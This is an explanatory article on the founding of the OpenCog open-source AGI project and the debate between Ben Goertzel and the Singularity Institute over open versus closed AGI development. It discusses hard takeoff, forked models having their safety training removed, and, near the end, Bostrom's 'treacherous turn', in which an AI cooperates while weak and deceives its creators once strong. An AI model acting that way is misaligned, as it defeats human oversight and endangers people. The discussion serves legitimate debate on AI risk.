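# Ben Goertzel's case for open-source AGI: Novamente, OpenCog and the dispute with the Singularity Institute

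## How did Novamente's private code become the open-source OpenCog project?

OpenCog is an open-source software project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason across many domains at human level or above. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and several colleagues started it in 2008 with code from his company, Novamente LLC. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit where Goertzel was then Director of Research, shared the cost. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, already believed that Novamente's system would kill everyone if it ever worked. By late 2010, the Institute had dropped the project.

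AGI contrasts with "narrow AI", software for one kind of task. In *Contemporary Approaches to Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel noted that narrow AI had come to dominate the field. He counted OpenCog among the few projects that aimed at AGI, along with older ones such as SOAR and Cyc.

Yudkowsky founded SIAI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Tyler Emerson ran it from 2004 to 2009. During those years, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute held its first Singularity Summits, which were public conferences, and received support from the investor Peter Thiel.

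Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit. Goertzel admired *Creating Friendly AI*, the treatise in which Yudkowsky set out the idea, and wrote a blurb calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". He also planned to give Novamente a goal named MaximizeFriendliness, which he described in *Novamente goal system* as very close to Yudkowsky's concept. The two men had been reading and answering each other for years before the Singularity Institute paid for any of Goertzel's work.

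Open-source software comes with its source code, the text programmers write, and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share that code. OpenCog's founders planned to use version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to offer its source code too. Encyclopedia.pub lists the stricter GNU Affero General Public License, which extends this duty to anyone who lets others use a changed version over a network. Both licences let people run the software for any purpose and develop a fork, or separate version, without asking the founders.

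### What Novamente had to give away

Goertzel had earlier founded Webmind, an AI company that ran out of money when the dot-com bubble burst. From 2001 he and his colleagues at Novamente developed a new design, the Novamente Cognition Engine. They kept its code private, and the firm supported itself by consulting. In a December 2004 mailing-list post, *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Goertzel (2004) wrote that funding AGI development from the small revenue of narrow-AI contracts was "*massively* too sluggish for our tastes". David Hart, who later managed OpenCog with him, was then raising funds for a nonprofit arm of Novamente.

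Novamente's technology was at an early stage. One tool, INLINK, turned English sentences into logical expressions with probabilities attached. Human users corrected its mistakes, which was meant to make later ones rarer. Goertzel (2005) wrote in March of that year that the module that reasoned over those expressions was a prototype. It did fairly well on simple tests of common sense, but only when someone gave it knowledge in a simple enough format; otherwise the computation grew too large. By early 2008 the team also had virtual dogs that lived in online worlds such as Second Life and learned tricks from human players. The programme of AGI-08 (2008), the first conference on artificial general intelligence, included a paper by Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and six co-authors on teaching such animals.

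### The release, month by month

According to *The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's wiki, SIAI began paying two people in January 2008 to prepare the code. Gustavo Gama, a systems programmer, worked full time, and Joel Pitt, an AI developer working on a doctorate, worked part time. On 28 February, Emerson (2008) announced the project to the Institute's supporters in *February 2008 Update*. Goertzel would lead it, and Hart, by now SIAI's Director of Open Source Projects, would manage it with him. Emerson gave no release date for the code, and for the moment volunteers could only join a discussion list.

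Days later, at AGI-08 in Memphis, Hart and Goertzel (2008) presented the framework in a five-page workshop paper, *OpenCog*, and promised version 1.0 within the year.

The work stayed mostly in-house through the spring. OpenCog's (2008) index of the developers' mailing list begins in March with test messages, followed by many automatic reports on whether the latest code would compile, including a long run of failures on 5 and 6 April. On 18 May Hart opened a thread about "preparing to move opencog to public VCS" (version control system, the shared archive where programmers keep code and its history). Pitt replied on 19 May, and Gama and Hart were still discussing the move on 21 May. Outsiders had been getting parts of the software since March, but the main archive was very unlikely to have been open to them before the end of May.

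Google's Summer of Code programme then paid eleven students to write free software for OpenCog. In October thirty people came to a developers' meeting at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View. The organisers attributed the turnout partly to interest from that year's Singularity Summit. Version 1.0 was late. On 11 January 2009 a contributor posting as ferrouswheel announced the project in a directory of open-source machine-learning software. The entry, *OpenCog* (ferrouswheel, 2009), still labelled it "pre-1.0".

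According to the wiki's list of sponsors, one founder, SIAI, was the major source of funding, and the other, Novamente, was the major source of staff and other resources. Google supported the student programmers.

According to a 2009 post by the OpenCog team, Novamente opened its code to speed up the work by bringing in more programmers and "more minds." A small software firm can hire only so many people, and Goertzel's 2004 complaint about consulting revenue makes that motive easy to believe. Separately, he thought open development would be safer than secret development.

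### How the software fits together

The founders split OpenCog into a general framework, which any AI researcher could use, and a particular AGI design to run on it.

AtomSpace, the centre of the framework, is a store of knowledge in the computer's working memory, where programs can reach it quickly. It holds symbolic knowledge, such as the explicit statement that a ball is a toy, and connectionist knowledge, which lies in the strengths of links between items, roughly as in a neural network. Every other part of the framework reads from and writes to this store, so one algorithm can use what another has worked out.

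CogServer schedules processor time for plug-in algorithms, which the developers called MindAgents. A developer's blog entry from about 2008, preserved by Open Hub, describes two of them. One spreads "short-term importance" from item to item, which directs the system's limited attention. The other performs Hebbian learning, which strengthens links between items that tend to be important at the same time.

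Two further algorithms carry most of the thinking:

- PLN, short for Probabilistic Logic Networks, draws conclusions from uncertain statements and works out how uncertain the conclusions are.
- MOSES evolves small programs. It generates variants, scores them on a task and breeds new variants from those that score best.

RelEx, a separate program, analyses English sentences before the rest of the system receives them.

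The virtual pets the team was building in 2009 show how the pieces were supposed to work together. A proxy, custom-written for each virtual world, connects the animal's body to a "brain" running on a separate server. If a player throws a ball and then acts out a trick, the proxy reports both events, and they go into AtomSpace alongside this dog's personality traits and uncertain rules for how dogs behave. On its turn, PLN might infer that fetching the ball will please the player. MOSES might search for a sequence of movements that resembles the trick, using the player's praise as the score. Much of this was still a plan. The team expected the pets to start with about the same abilities as Novamente's dogs and to gain language later.

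OpenCogPrime, later renamed CogPrime, is Goertzel's own design for an AGI built on the OpenCog framework. It rests on his theory of cognitive synergy, which holds that general intelligence should emerge if several kinds of learning and reasoning combine in the right way, and that the combination matters more than any single algorithm. In *CogPrime*, Goertzel (2012) argued that a finished system would reach human-level intelligence after a modest amount of experience in a fairly rich world. He described the argument as qualitative, and nobody had a finished system on which to test it.

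Programmers could use AtomSpace even if they thought cognitive synergy was mistaken, and Emerson invited replacement components and rival cognitive architectures in the announcement. SIAI was therefore nominally sponsoring a neutral platform, but Goertzel led both the platform and the most ambitious project on it.

### Why SIAI paid for a project that some of its people distrusted

In a passage of his announcement headed "OpenCog safety", Emerson wrote that the ethics of open-source AGI deserved serious analysis and that the Institute's staff were working on it. He reported that Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin researcher who was about to speak at AGI-08, thought a broad community of developers could provide oversight that a small closed team could not. Hibbard was a critic of the Institute, and in *SIAI critique*, his web page on earlier debates with it, he accused it of contempt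 for the democratic process. Emerson added that the open approach carried "obvious risks" as the software grew more intelligent. But he wrote that early versions would "fall extremely short of AGI", so the hard questions would arise in practice only later, even if the project went very well.

That reasoning is sound for the code of 2008, but it doesn't address what SIAI would do if the software became dangerous, since the founders can't recall copies that other people already hold under an open licence.

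In January 2005 Yudkowsky had written that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die", and that if he believed otherwise he would be working for Goertzel. His view had not softened by the time the Institute was paying OpenCog's programmers. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), published on 30 September, explained why he would not try to build an AGI before he knew how to make it safe. He told a commenter that he had worked out a handful of basic problems, that would-be AGI builders wanted to press on without understanding even those, and that "they look like automatic killers to me". Goertzel replied mildly in the same discussion that Yudkowsky was proposing to do theoretical AI research, which plenty of academics already did, if for somewhat different motives.

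Followers of the Institute noticed the contradiction and asked about it online. Yudkowsky answered briefly that he and Goertzel were each convinced that the other was "mostly harmless". One follower asked whether he considered Goertzel harmless because of his sane way of thinking or his perceived impotence. Yudkowsky replied, "Wholly perceived impotence". In other words, he could tolerate the project because he did not expect it to succeed. One questioner, still unsatisfied, wondered about other AGI builders for whom Goertzel might find money, partly thanks to his position at the Institute, and about the message to the public when an institute that warns of AI employs someone who is trying to build it.

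Reputation probably played a part as well. Someone writing as a member of the Institute recalled outsiders complaining that SIAI wrote no code and that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials. OpenCog and Goertzel's title answered these complaints respectively, but the writer thought neither changed how seriously people took the Institute, and that famous supporters such as Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had done more. The writer was speaking in hindsight and did not say that Emerson sponsored OpenCog for the sake of appearances, though some readers took it that way. Another comment from inside the Institute described the project as Emerson's idea. Its writer said that Goertzel had never drawn a salary from SIAI and had long opposed its ideas, and that Emerson had at one point thought it would be good to fund one of his projects.

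These accounts are compatible. Emerson wanted the project, and the 2008 code was too weak for its publication to alarm even a colleague who thought a finished OpenCog would be fatal.

### How the sponsorship and the title ended

The date Goertzel became Director of Research is uncertain. Hibbard puts it in early 2007. Other accounts put it in 2008, and Goertzel (2010) ties the title to the period when SIAI was helping to fund OpenCog. Emerson's February 2008 announcement mentions the title in passing, without suggesting it was new, which slightly favours Hibbard's date.

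A biographical page from the period, *Ben Goertzel*, describes him as overseeing the direction of SIAI's research division, but by his own account he directed only OpenCog. Other people ran the rest of the institute's research. Occasional talk of working in a more unified way came to nothing, which he thought was normal for a small organisation.

Support for OpenCog shrank when Emerson handed the leadership of the Institute to Michael Vassar in 2009, so SIAI's serious backing lasted a year or two at most. The Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up his title, which no longer described anything he did. He stayed on as an adviser and spoke warmly of SIAI, whose money he called instrumental in getting OpenCog started. According to Goertzel, the Institute's researchers had by then stopped trying to do practical AGI work because they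 believed what he named the "Scary Idea", that building AGI without a design proved safe would very probably end humanity. This account comes almost entirely from Goertzel, who had lost a sponsor but had no evident quarrel with it, and Vassar's own reasons may have been different.

### Did Novamente keep the important parts?

In 2011, users of LessWrong, a discussion site where many of SIAI's supporters gathered, argued over how open the code really was. The argument began with Alexander Kruel's post *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, which reported that Goertzel chose OpenCog when Kruel asked him which charity should get a hypothetical $100,000. A commenter whom others called Louie objected that he had tried to contribute and found that the public code lacked huge components that Novamente still owned. He wrote that nobody could compile or run what was left, and that Goertzel was holding the key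 parts "hostage" until someone paid for them.

One of OpenCog's leaders called the accusation spurious. The team had released all the major features as it cleaned them up during 2008 and 2009, and the wiki had instructions for compiling them. Some interesting features existed only in Novamente's private code, but programmers had written them hurriedly for commercial contracts, and rewriting them was now easier than repairing them. A second developer said OpenCog needed no proprietary additions and was already better and cleaner than the code it grew from.

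Louie then conceded that the software might have improved since he downloaded it in November 2009, about a year and a half earlier. At that time, though, according to comments in the code, pieces were missing because Novamente had not yet released them. One of the developers agreed that code from closed projects had continued to arrive in stages, but said its absence had never stopped the core framework from compiling and running. The developers apologised for their tone, and Louie wrote that he would love to support OpenCog.

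They disagreed less about the facts than it sounded. Novamente did not hand over everything at once in 2008, and some of its features never moved to OpenCog in their original form. The project's own description credits Novamente with donating "a significant amount" of the initial code, which is less than the common claim that the company released the source of its engine. Whether the core worked in November 2009 is unclear, because the only accounts are from one developer and one frustrated user, and they conflict. Louie, however, never asked for help on the mailing list or in the chat channel, where the developers were used to guiding people through the installation.

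Another of Louie's remarks bears more directly on Novamente's reason for opening the code. He had seen no sign of active development by anyone outside the Novamente and OpenCog teams, and had concluded that to contribute he would need a job with them or a way into the inner circle. The developers disputed this less firmly than his account of the missing code. One admitted that the programming interface was "really tough to understand and use". He wrote that, apart from a group in Hong Kong with a two-year grant and some students at a laboratory in China, the team could work on OpenCog only through loosely related contracts, which did not always help the project.

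## Why did Goertzel think open development would be safer?

Goertzel gave his fullest answer in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012), four years after OpenCog's release. By then, SIAI already preferred closed development. The paper describes two ways of building AGI. In the closed approach, whoever sets up the project picks a group for scientific brilliance, moral uprightness or some other quality, and the group works in secret. In the open approach, developers work in public, as Linux programmers do. Pitt had helped prepare OpenCog's code for release, so he and Goertzel were both defending their own project.

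They did not think anyone could guarantee that a mind far more intelligent than a human would be Friendly, but they hoped to improve the odds. They were just as modest in their claim for openness, calling their preference intuitive and their reasons qualitative, and declining to argue the point rigorously. They wrote that balancing the risks exactly was impossible because it required too many assumptions. Goertzel later recommended the paper on his website as an in-depth discussion of the value of open source, but the part that compares open with closed development is only a few hundred words long.

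### Distrust of small groups

Goertzel and Pitt began with their scepticism about "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the members are saints. Their complaint is about judgement more than motives, since a well-meaning group can still be wrong about what everyone else wants. An open project can also have a small, self-appointed group in charge, as OpenCog did, but outsiders can see what the leaders are doing and can leave with a copy of the code.

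Hibbard had already made a more careful version of the argument in his AGI-08 paper, *Open Source AI*. Experts often act as agents for other people, as officials do for voters and executives for shareholders. An agent may serve himself instead, so an essential protection is transparency, which lets the people he represents see what he decides and why. Hibbard thought the designers of superhuman AI, and the leaders who control the money for it, would represent all of humanity whether they wanted to or not. With so much at stake, they would be intensely tempted to act corruptly. He wanted law and public opinion to recognise them as humanity's agents, and he thought transparency would then have to include open-source designs.

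Hibbard also expected openness to set a cooperative tone once AI became a political issue, because it would reassure members of the public that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decisions. SIAI's position puzzled him because its long-time leader wanted strict constraints on AI but, in Hibbard's view, despised politics, and Hibbard could not see who other than governments would enforce the constraints. As evidence for openness, he cited his experience of releasing Vis5D, a 3D visualisation program, as open source in 1989. None of his fears about the release came true, and the users' generosity surprised him. He called this evidence anecdotal, and it is also weak evidence about AGI because nobody can do much harm with a visualisation program.

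The comparison with agents supports inspection more strongly than publication. Auditors can examine a company's books without the company publishing them, and a government could likewise appoint inspectors to read an AGI project's code. Goertzel and Pitt asked whether there was a meaningful middle course, but they did not propose one. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) gave a reason to doubt that inspectors would be enough. He wrote that AI's complexity makes it an ideal candidate for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to regulate it. He thought an informed public could prevent that.

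### Many contributors and many eyes

Goertzel and Pitt also argued that an open project can draw on the intelligence of people all over the world. In *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 article that accompanied a petition, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues added that no company or government laboratory can match the range of cultures and expertise in a large open project such as Linux. They expected this diversity to make the system sturdier and better at handling complicated situations.

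Some readers of the petition were alarmed, and Goertzel answered them in *Transparent AGI* (2016). He wrote that commercial goals, even harmless ones, bias developers and lead them to overlook certain risks. He argued that if a small elite team could do better work, nothing would stop it from taking the public code and perfecting its own version. He also compared building AGI to building the core of an operating system, subtle technical work that open-source programmers have done well, while companies have done better at polishing user interfaces.

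Goertzel granted that much depends on what AGI turns out to be like. If a fairly simple trick gives a large advantage to anyone who knows it, there is a reasonable case for keeping it secret, provided the people who hold it can be trusted. If AGI needs many different components that work together, a large community has more to offer and there is less to gain from secrecy. The second possibility is close to his own theory of cognitive synergy, so people who doubt that theory have less reason to share his confidence in openness. Louie's complaint in 2011 also suggests that allowing people to contribute doesn't mean they will.

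Goertzel and Pitt also argued that more readers should find more mistakes. They cited Linus's law, a motto named after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Closed projects find it very hard to get criticism of the same quality, they wrote, and outside theorists cannot look for flaws in a design they have never seen.

Hibbard applied this to SIAI researchers' hope of proving that an AI would stay friendly. The AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would remain friendly. Hibbard sided with Legg because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, but his case for openness doesn't depend on who was right. If no proof is possible, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to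 search the design for flaws. If a proof is possible, it may contain errors, which mathematicians are best able to find once it is published. Outsiders would also need to see the design to check that it meets the proof's conditions.

This is the best technical reason, but source code shows only part of what a learning system will do. Goertzel and Pitt wanted their AGI to learn much of its ethics from teachers and experience. A programmer could read all of OpenCog's code without finding out what a particular copy had been taught. That would require examining the contents of the copy's AtomSpace, which are only partly in a form that people can read. Publishing a repair also doesn't fix every copy, since someone who finds the flaw useful can keep an uncorrected one.

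### Secrets that leak

Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that a closed group could keep AGI from malevolent people. Somebody might subvert its leaders, an outside party might seize the project by force, or a member might defect for money or power, or after a quarrel. In *Transparent AGI*, Goertzel added that big companies have constant staff turnover, so they would struggle to keep a secret for the years that AGI would take. He thought these companies were far ahead of secret government laboratories, and he doubted that governments would keep secrets better, given the number of spies.

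Leaks seldom give everyone a design at once, though. In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) pointed out that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and let the Soviet Union steal the schematics. Several more countries now have nuclear weapons, and the world has survived. Imperfect secrecy kept most countries from getting the bomb for decades. A closed AGI project that leaked in the same way might still gain valuable time.

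Hibbard had foreseen the comparison with weapons and rejected it. He accepted that humanity had arguably benefited from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons. But he argued that those weapons are useful only for killing and harming people, and that the elites who control them have reasons not to use them, since doing so would destroy productive capacity and the elites' own legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would lose no productive capacity and would gain power. It could also use AI to stop anyone else from building AI, whereas nuclear and biological weapons are much less useful for stopping others from building them.

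The differences Hibbard identifies between AGI and nuclear weapons suggest that a monopoly on AGI would be more tempting to abuse, but not that AGI would be any safer than nuclear weapons if everyone had it.

### What if the wrong people copy the code?

In 2010 Goertzel wrote that he was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs, in which an AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human level. He admitted that his own approach carried this risk. This is awkward for an advocate of open source, because publishing the code makes it easier for such people to get.

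Alexander thought carelessness was a bigger danger than malice. He was responding to the launch of OpenAI, whose founders were then promising to share what they developed. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if she publishes her work before the tests are done, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person in the world decides when the AI first runs.

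Alexander's argument assumes that AI will improve very quickly and be hard to control. He acknowledged that OpenAI's plan made more sense if progress was slow. Goertzel's concern about nasty humans depends on neither assumption, since they could do great harm with an AGI that improved slowly and did exactly what they told it.

Goertzel and Pitt replied that the public can already read about many very dangerous technologies, but terrorist groups make little use of them because their members usually can't turn published knowledge of advanced technology into a working system. They conceded that they could not estimate how much protection this lack of skill gives. It probably gives less against software than against most weapons. Someone who reads a scientific paper about a pathogen still has to do difficult laboratory work, whereas a finished program may need only a suitable computer. An AGI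 could also supply much of the skill that its user lacked. The reply also doesn't cover Dr. Amoral, who is a competent engineer, or a hostile government.

Hibbard answered in 2008 that benign and competent people would have to out-compete the others, and that their AIs would then have to stop the bad ones. He expected AI to appear first in a liberal democracy, and he thought democratic governments controlled more technological resources than any other institution. He also thought these governments would have time to act. A brain has to learn by interacting with the world, so years or even decades might pass between human-level AI and an explosive increase in intelligence.

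By 2016 Hibbard was relying more on detection. He argued that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, so governments could find secret projects and stop them. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, he added that algorithms alone give bad actors little advantage, because they would also need data about the world, and gathering it would expose them.

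Goertzel cannot easily use this reply, because he and Pitt had written that monitoring AGI development would be "next to impossible" once AGI was visibly within reach. If so, governments could not find the secret projects that Hibbard wanted them to stop.

In their 2012 paper, Goertzel and Pitt imagined two teams using separate forks of the same code for opposite purposes. One team might try to build an "AGI Nanny", a system of at least human-level intelligence with the power to police humanity and block more advanced AGI until people understood it better. The other might hurry towards a rapidly self-improving AGI. Goertzel and Pitt did not dwell on the implication that anything the careful team published would help the hasty one.

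Goertzel's most considered reply to the misuse objection, in *Transparent AGI*, compared misuse with other dangers. A malicious group might get hold of an AGI. A well-meaning group, or one with narrow aims such as profit or national security, might build an AGI that went wrong. He granted that openness seems to make the first outcome more likely. But if open development leads to sturdier and more beneficial AGI, it makes the other outcomes less likely, especially the one involving narrow aims. This is a sensible way to frame the choice, though it depends on the premise that openness leads to better AGI, which Goertzel strongly suspected but had not shown. He said he had no simple, knockout argument.

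Goertzel has since moved some way towards his critics. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), he called forkability the crux. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, anyone can download the model, train away its safety conditioning and run it privately. Goertzel now wants AGI to run on a decentralised network, so that a copy cut off from the network would lose much of its ability. He acknowledged that a determined state might rebuild enough of the network, and that a terrorist group might need only an AGI a tenth as intelligent to make a bioweapon. He added that secrecy gives no robust protection against this either, which may be true but leaves him without a good answer to the danger he feared most in 2010.

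### Could governments stop AGI instead?

If governments could halt AGI everywhere, nobody would have to choose between the open and closed approaches, but Goertzel and Pitt thought a worldwide halt very unlikely. They considered the choice separately for the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, their term for an achievement that would make human-level AGI look feasible to politicians and the public, much as the Soviet satellite did for space flight in 1957.

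After such a moment, they argued, the benefits would be so obvious that some countries would press on regardless of what the others agreed. Negotiations would move more slowly than the technology. Foreign governments would also find an AGI project much harder to detect from a distance than a nuclear test. A ban that some countries broke could be worse than none, because it would shift the work to "rogue nations" with less interest in ethics.

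A ban imposed before the Sputnik moment would have to cover useful everyday software, since nobody can say exactly where narrow AI ends and early AGI begins. A dozen AGI experts had tried at a workshop to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definitive conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt thought it absurd to imagine the US government forcing search engines back to the standard of AltaVista in 1997.

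Goertzel and Pitt argue persuasively against an outright ban, but they say little about milder measures, such as inspecting the largest projects. Their argument also depends on what kind of computers AGI needs. In 2026 Goertzel wrote that a verified pause is conceivable only if the most advanced AI requires large training runs on hardware that is easy to identify. He expects AGI to run on scattered, ordinary machines. If Hibbard was right in 2016 that AGI would first need resources few institutions have, governments could monitor those institutions, and a ban would be easier to enforce than Goertzel and Pitt supposed.

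### The nine methods

Most of the 2012 paper is about how to make an AGI Friendly. The authors wrote that some of their suggestions rely on an open approach, but did not say which.

| Method | What it involves | Does it need an open project? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build in a capacity for ethical knowledge | The AGI can learn ethics in several ways, including rules, habits and responses to other people's feelings | No |
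| 2. Teach ethics in stages | Teachers reward, correct and explain, starting with simple matters such as sharing | No |
| 3. Give it stable goals | The system derives its subgoals from a few lasting top goals | No |
| 4. Keep early self-improvement slow | The system consults people and other AGIs as it changes itself | No, and a fork could drop the rule |
| 5. Link it to the "Global Brain" | The system learns values from many people over the internet | It needs public participation, but not public code |
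| 6. Build consensus | People who disagree work out values they can all accept | It needs public participation, but not public code |
| 7. Create a community of AGIs | AGIs with similar ethics correct one that goes wrong | Openness helps, but one owner could run them all |
| 8. Advance software and ethics together | Researchers revise both as they learn from each stage | Openness helps outside theorists but makes the pace harder to control |
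| 9. Develop AGI sooner | Serious work begins before computers get much faster | No |

A closed project could use most of the list, because the first three methods concern design and teaching, which don't depend on who holds the code. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1*, the book by Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller on the CogPrime design, also devotes a part to cognitive and ethical development.

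The fifth and sixth methods do most to turn distrust of elites into a practical proposal. Yudkowsky had suggested that a specialised program should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt preferred to have people do this themselves. They pointed to a technique that had helped to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa, in which opponents explore possible futures together in detail. The aim is to blend views rather than average them, and each side has to agree that the result keeps enough of what matters to it. This would give the public a say over an AGI's goals, but a closed laboratory could run the same process, and an open licence would not oblige anyone who forked the code to keep the agreed goals.

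### "Sooner not later"

Goertzel and Pitt's ninth method for making AGI safer was to start developing it early. They reasoned that the same ideas would take longer to develop with the computers and programming tools of 2012 than with those of ten or twenty years later. They thought progress in 2012 was slow enough for ethical theory to keep up, so starting early would let researchers do more of the work before it sped up.

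Suppose, for example, that computing power doubles every two years. Over ten years it would double five times, making computers 32 times as fast, so a run that takes 32 weeks now would take one week. A team working then could complete 32 runs in the time today's team waits for one, but would have only a week to think during each.

It is less clear whether an early start gives people more time overall. Suppose, again only for illustration, that AGI requires work that would take twenty years on today's computers, and that computing speed is the only limit. A team that starts now and keeps upgrading its machines finishes in about six years. A team that waits ten years finishes about seven months after it starts. The early start gives people about six years to study partly built AGIs instead of seven months, but it also brings AGI forward by more than four years.

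Whether six years of experiments are worth more than a later deadline depends on how people learn to make AGI safe. Goertzel expected them to learn mainly by building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying how they behave. On that view, the experiments are worth more. Someone who thinks theorists can make progress without such systems would rather have the extra years before anyone builds them.

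Readers discussed the paper on LessWrong under the title *[link] Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. The person who posted it found the argument against regulation pretty convincing, but did not think the paper's approach would work if there was a hard takeoff or if hardware had run far ahead of software. An early start might help with the hardware problem, since researchers would use new computing power as it arrived instead of letting it build up. A commenter called the ninth method a little shaky and noted that Goertzel would benefit if people followed it. His interest doesn't make the reasoning wrong, and the authors said openly that this reasoning was why they were working on OpenCog.

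Combining an early start with open code creates a more serious difficulty. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to make progress before people "relatively unconcerned with ethics" could rush ahead on much faster computers. But if OpenCog was still unfinished when those computers arrived, those people could download its code, and the years of slow, careful work behind it would shorten their path to AGI.

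## Why did people at the Singularity Institute disagree, and what did Goertzel answer?

In the autumn of 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post about his AGI project, and many readers influenced by SIAI commented that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure an AGI was safe was "committing the Holocaust". He replied on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but disputed the stronger claim that it very probably would unless its builders could prove their design safe.

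Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear statement of the argument. He therefore assembled one from what people around SIAI had told him:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon develop values with little or no respect for ours.
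3. Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff is very likely to produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a design proved Friendly.

Goertzel thought the conclusion followed if one accepted the premises. LessWrong users discussed his post under the same title, and one wrote that his summary matched what they had been reading on the site. But nobody there could point to a single document that made the whole case. Someone suggested a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky, but a reader who looked through it found little like the argument Goertzel wanted.

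### Would an AGI care about people?

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe. A LessWrong user offered a less mystical version, in which an AGI would treat people well because cooperation pays off in the long run. Others replied that trade is worthwhile only with a partner who offers something you can't make more easily yourself, and that an AGI able to turn people into something more useful would gain more by doing that than by cooperating with them. When one of them asked about his empathy for an E. coli bacterium, the user said he had "zero".

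Goertzel's better objection was that nobody proposes to build a random mind. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with SIAI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, he described raising it in 2010, when SIAI's Anna Salamon gave a guest lecture to a class that he and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He answered that he wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it with care and bring it into society. She replied that the risk was still not zero, so it was better to be safe than sorry.

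This answers the argument about random minds, but it doesn't show that an AGI will turn out as its builders intend. That depends on whether human value is fragile. Goertzel doubted that it was, because human values have changed over history, already take many forms and seem fairly robust. A LessWrong commenter thought he had misdescribed the worry, and that the main problem is that roughly human values are very hard to build into a machine and most AGI programmers underestimate the difficulty. Another compared AGI to ordinary software, where untested parts nearly always have bugs. An AGI might fix many of its own bugs, but it would not want to fix one in its goals.

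The commenters have the stronger argument here. The people whose values changed over history all had human brains, so we can learn little from those changes about how closely a machine must match human values for the result to be tolerable.

### Can anyone prove an AGI safe?

Goertzel also doubted that SIAI's remedy was possible. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, including assumptions about physics, which physicists sometimes revise. A proof also needs a precise goal, whereas "safety" and "Friendliness" are vague everyday terms. People understand their values mainly through habit, empathy and remembered experience, so he expected an AGI to learn those values best by dealing with people. Nobody can guarantee the result of such learning. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would have to be somewhat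 unpredictable.

Goertzel's own design, GOLEM, came closest to being an exception. It described a superintelligent AI that could rewrite itself extensively and might plausibly keep its original goals each time. He considered it closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything SIAI had made public. But GOLEM would use far too much computing power to be practical, and in 2012 he was unsure whether anyone could ever build it. Even a working GOLEM would only preserve the goals it was given, so someone would still have to define Friendliness precisely, which Goertzel thought might be infeasible.

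Goertzel has kept to this view. In May 2024 he responded to a paper on guaranteed safe AI with a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

Even if no one can prove an AGI safe, that doesn't by itself justify developing it openly. One LessWrong commenter also thought a complete proof infeasible, but saw a wide range of possible precautions between proving an AGI safe and hoping for the best. The commenter complained that AI researchers seemed to publish everything and take no precautions.

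### Build first, then decide

Goertzel's alternative was to build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory of AGI from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an AGI Nanny. He thought people would die because of the wait for a proof, since advanced AGI could help to cure diseases. He replied to the comment about the Holocaust that people who avoid creating beneficial AGI because of speculative worries are "killing my grandma".

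SIAI's supporters feared that one of the early systems would take off before anyone had learned enough. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different difficulty in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. If that can happen, good behaviour in a childlike AI is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is more capable. Goertzel (2015), in a review also called *Superintelligence*, answered that there was no reason to think such a turn especially likely, and that researchers could look for it in systems below human level. For example, they could test whether an AI's relationship with its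 creators affects the chance of such a turn. These experiments might show when weak systems deceive people, but they can't rule out a change that happens only in strong systems.

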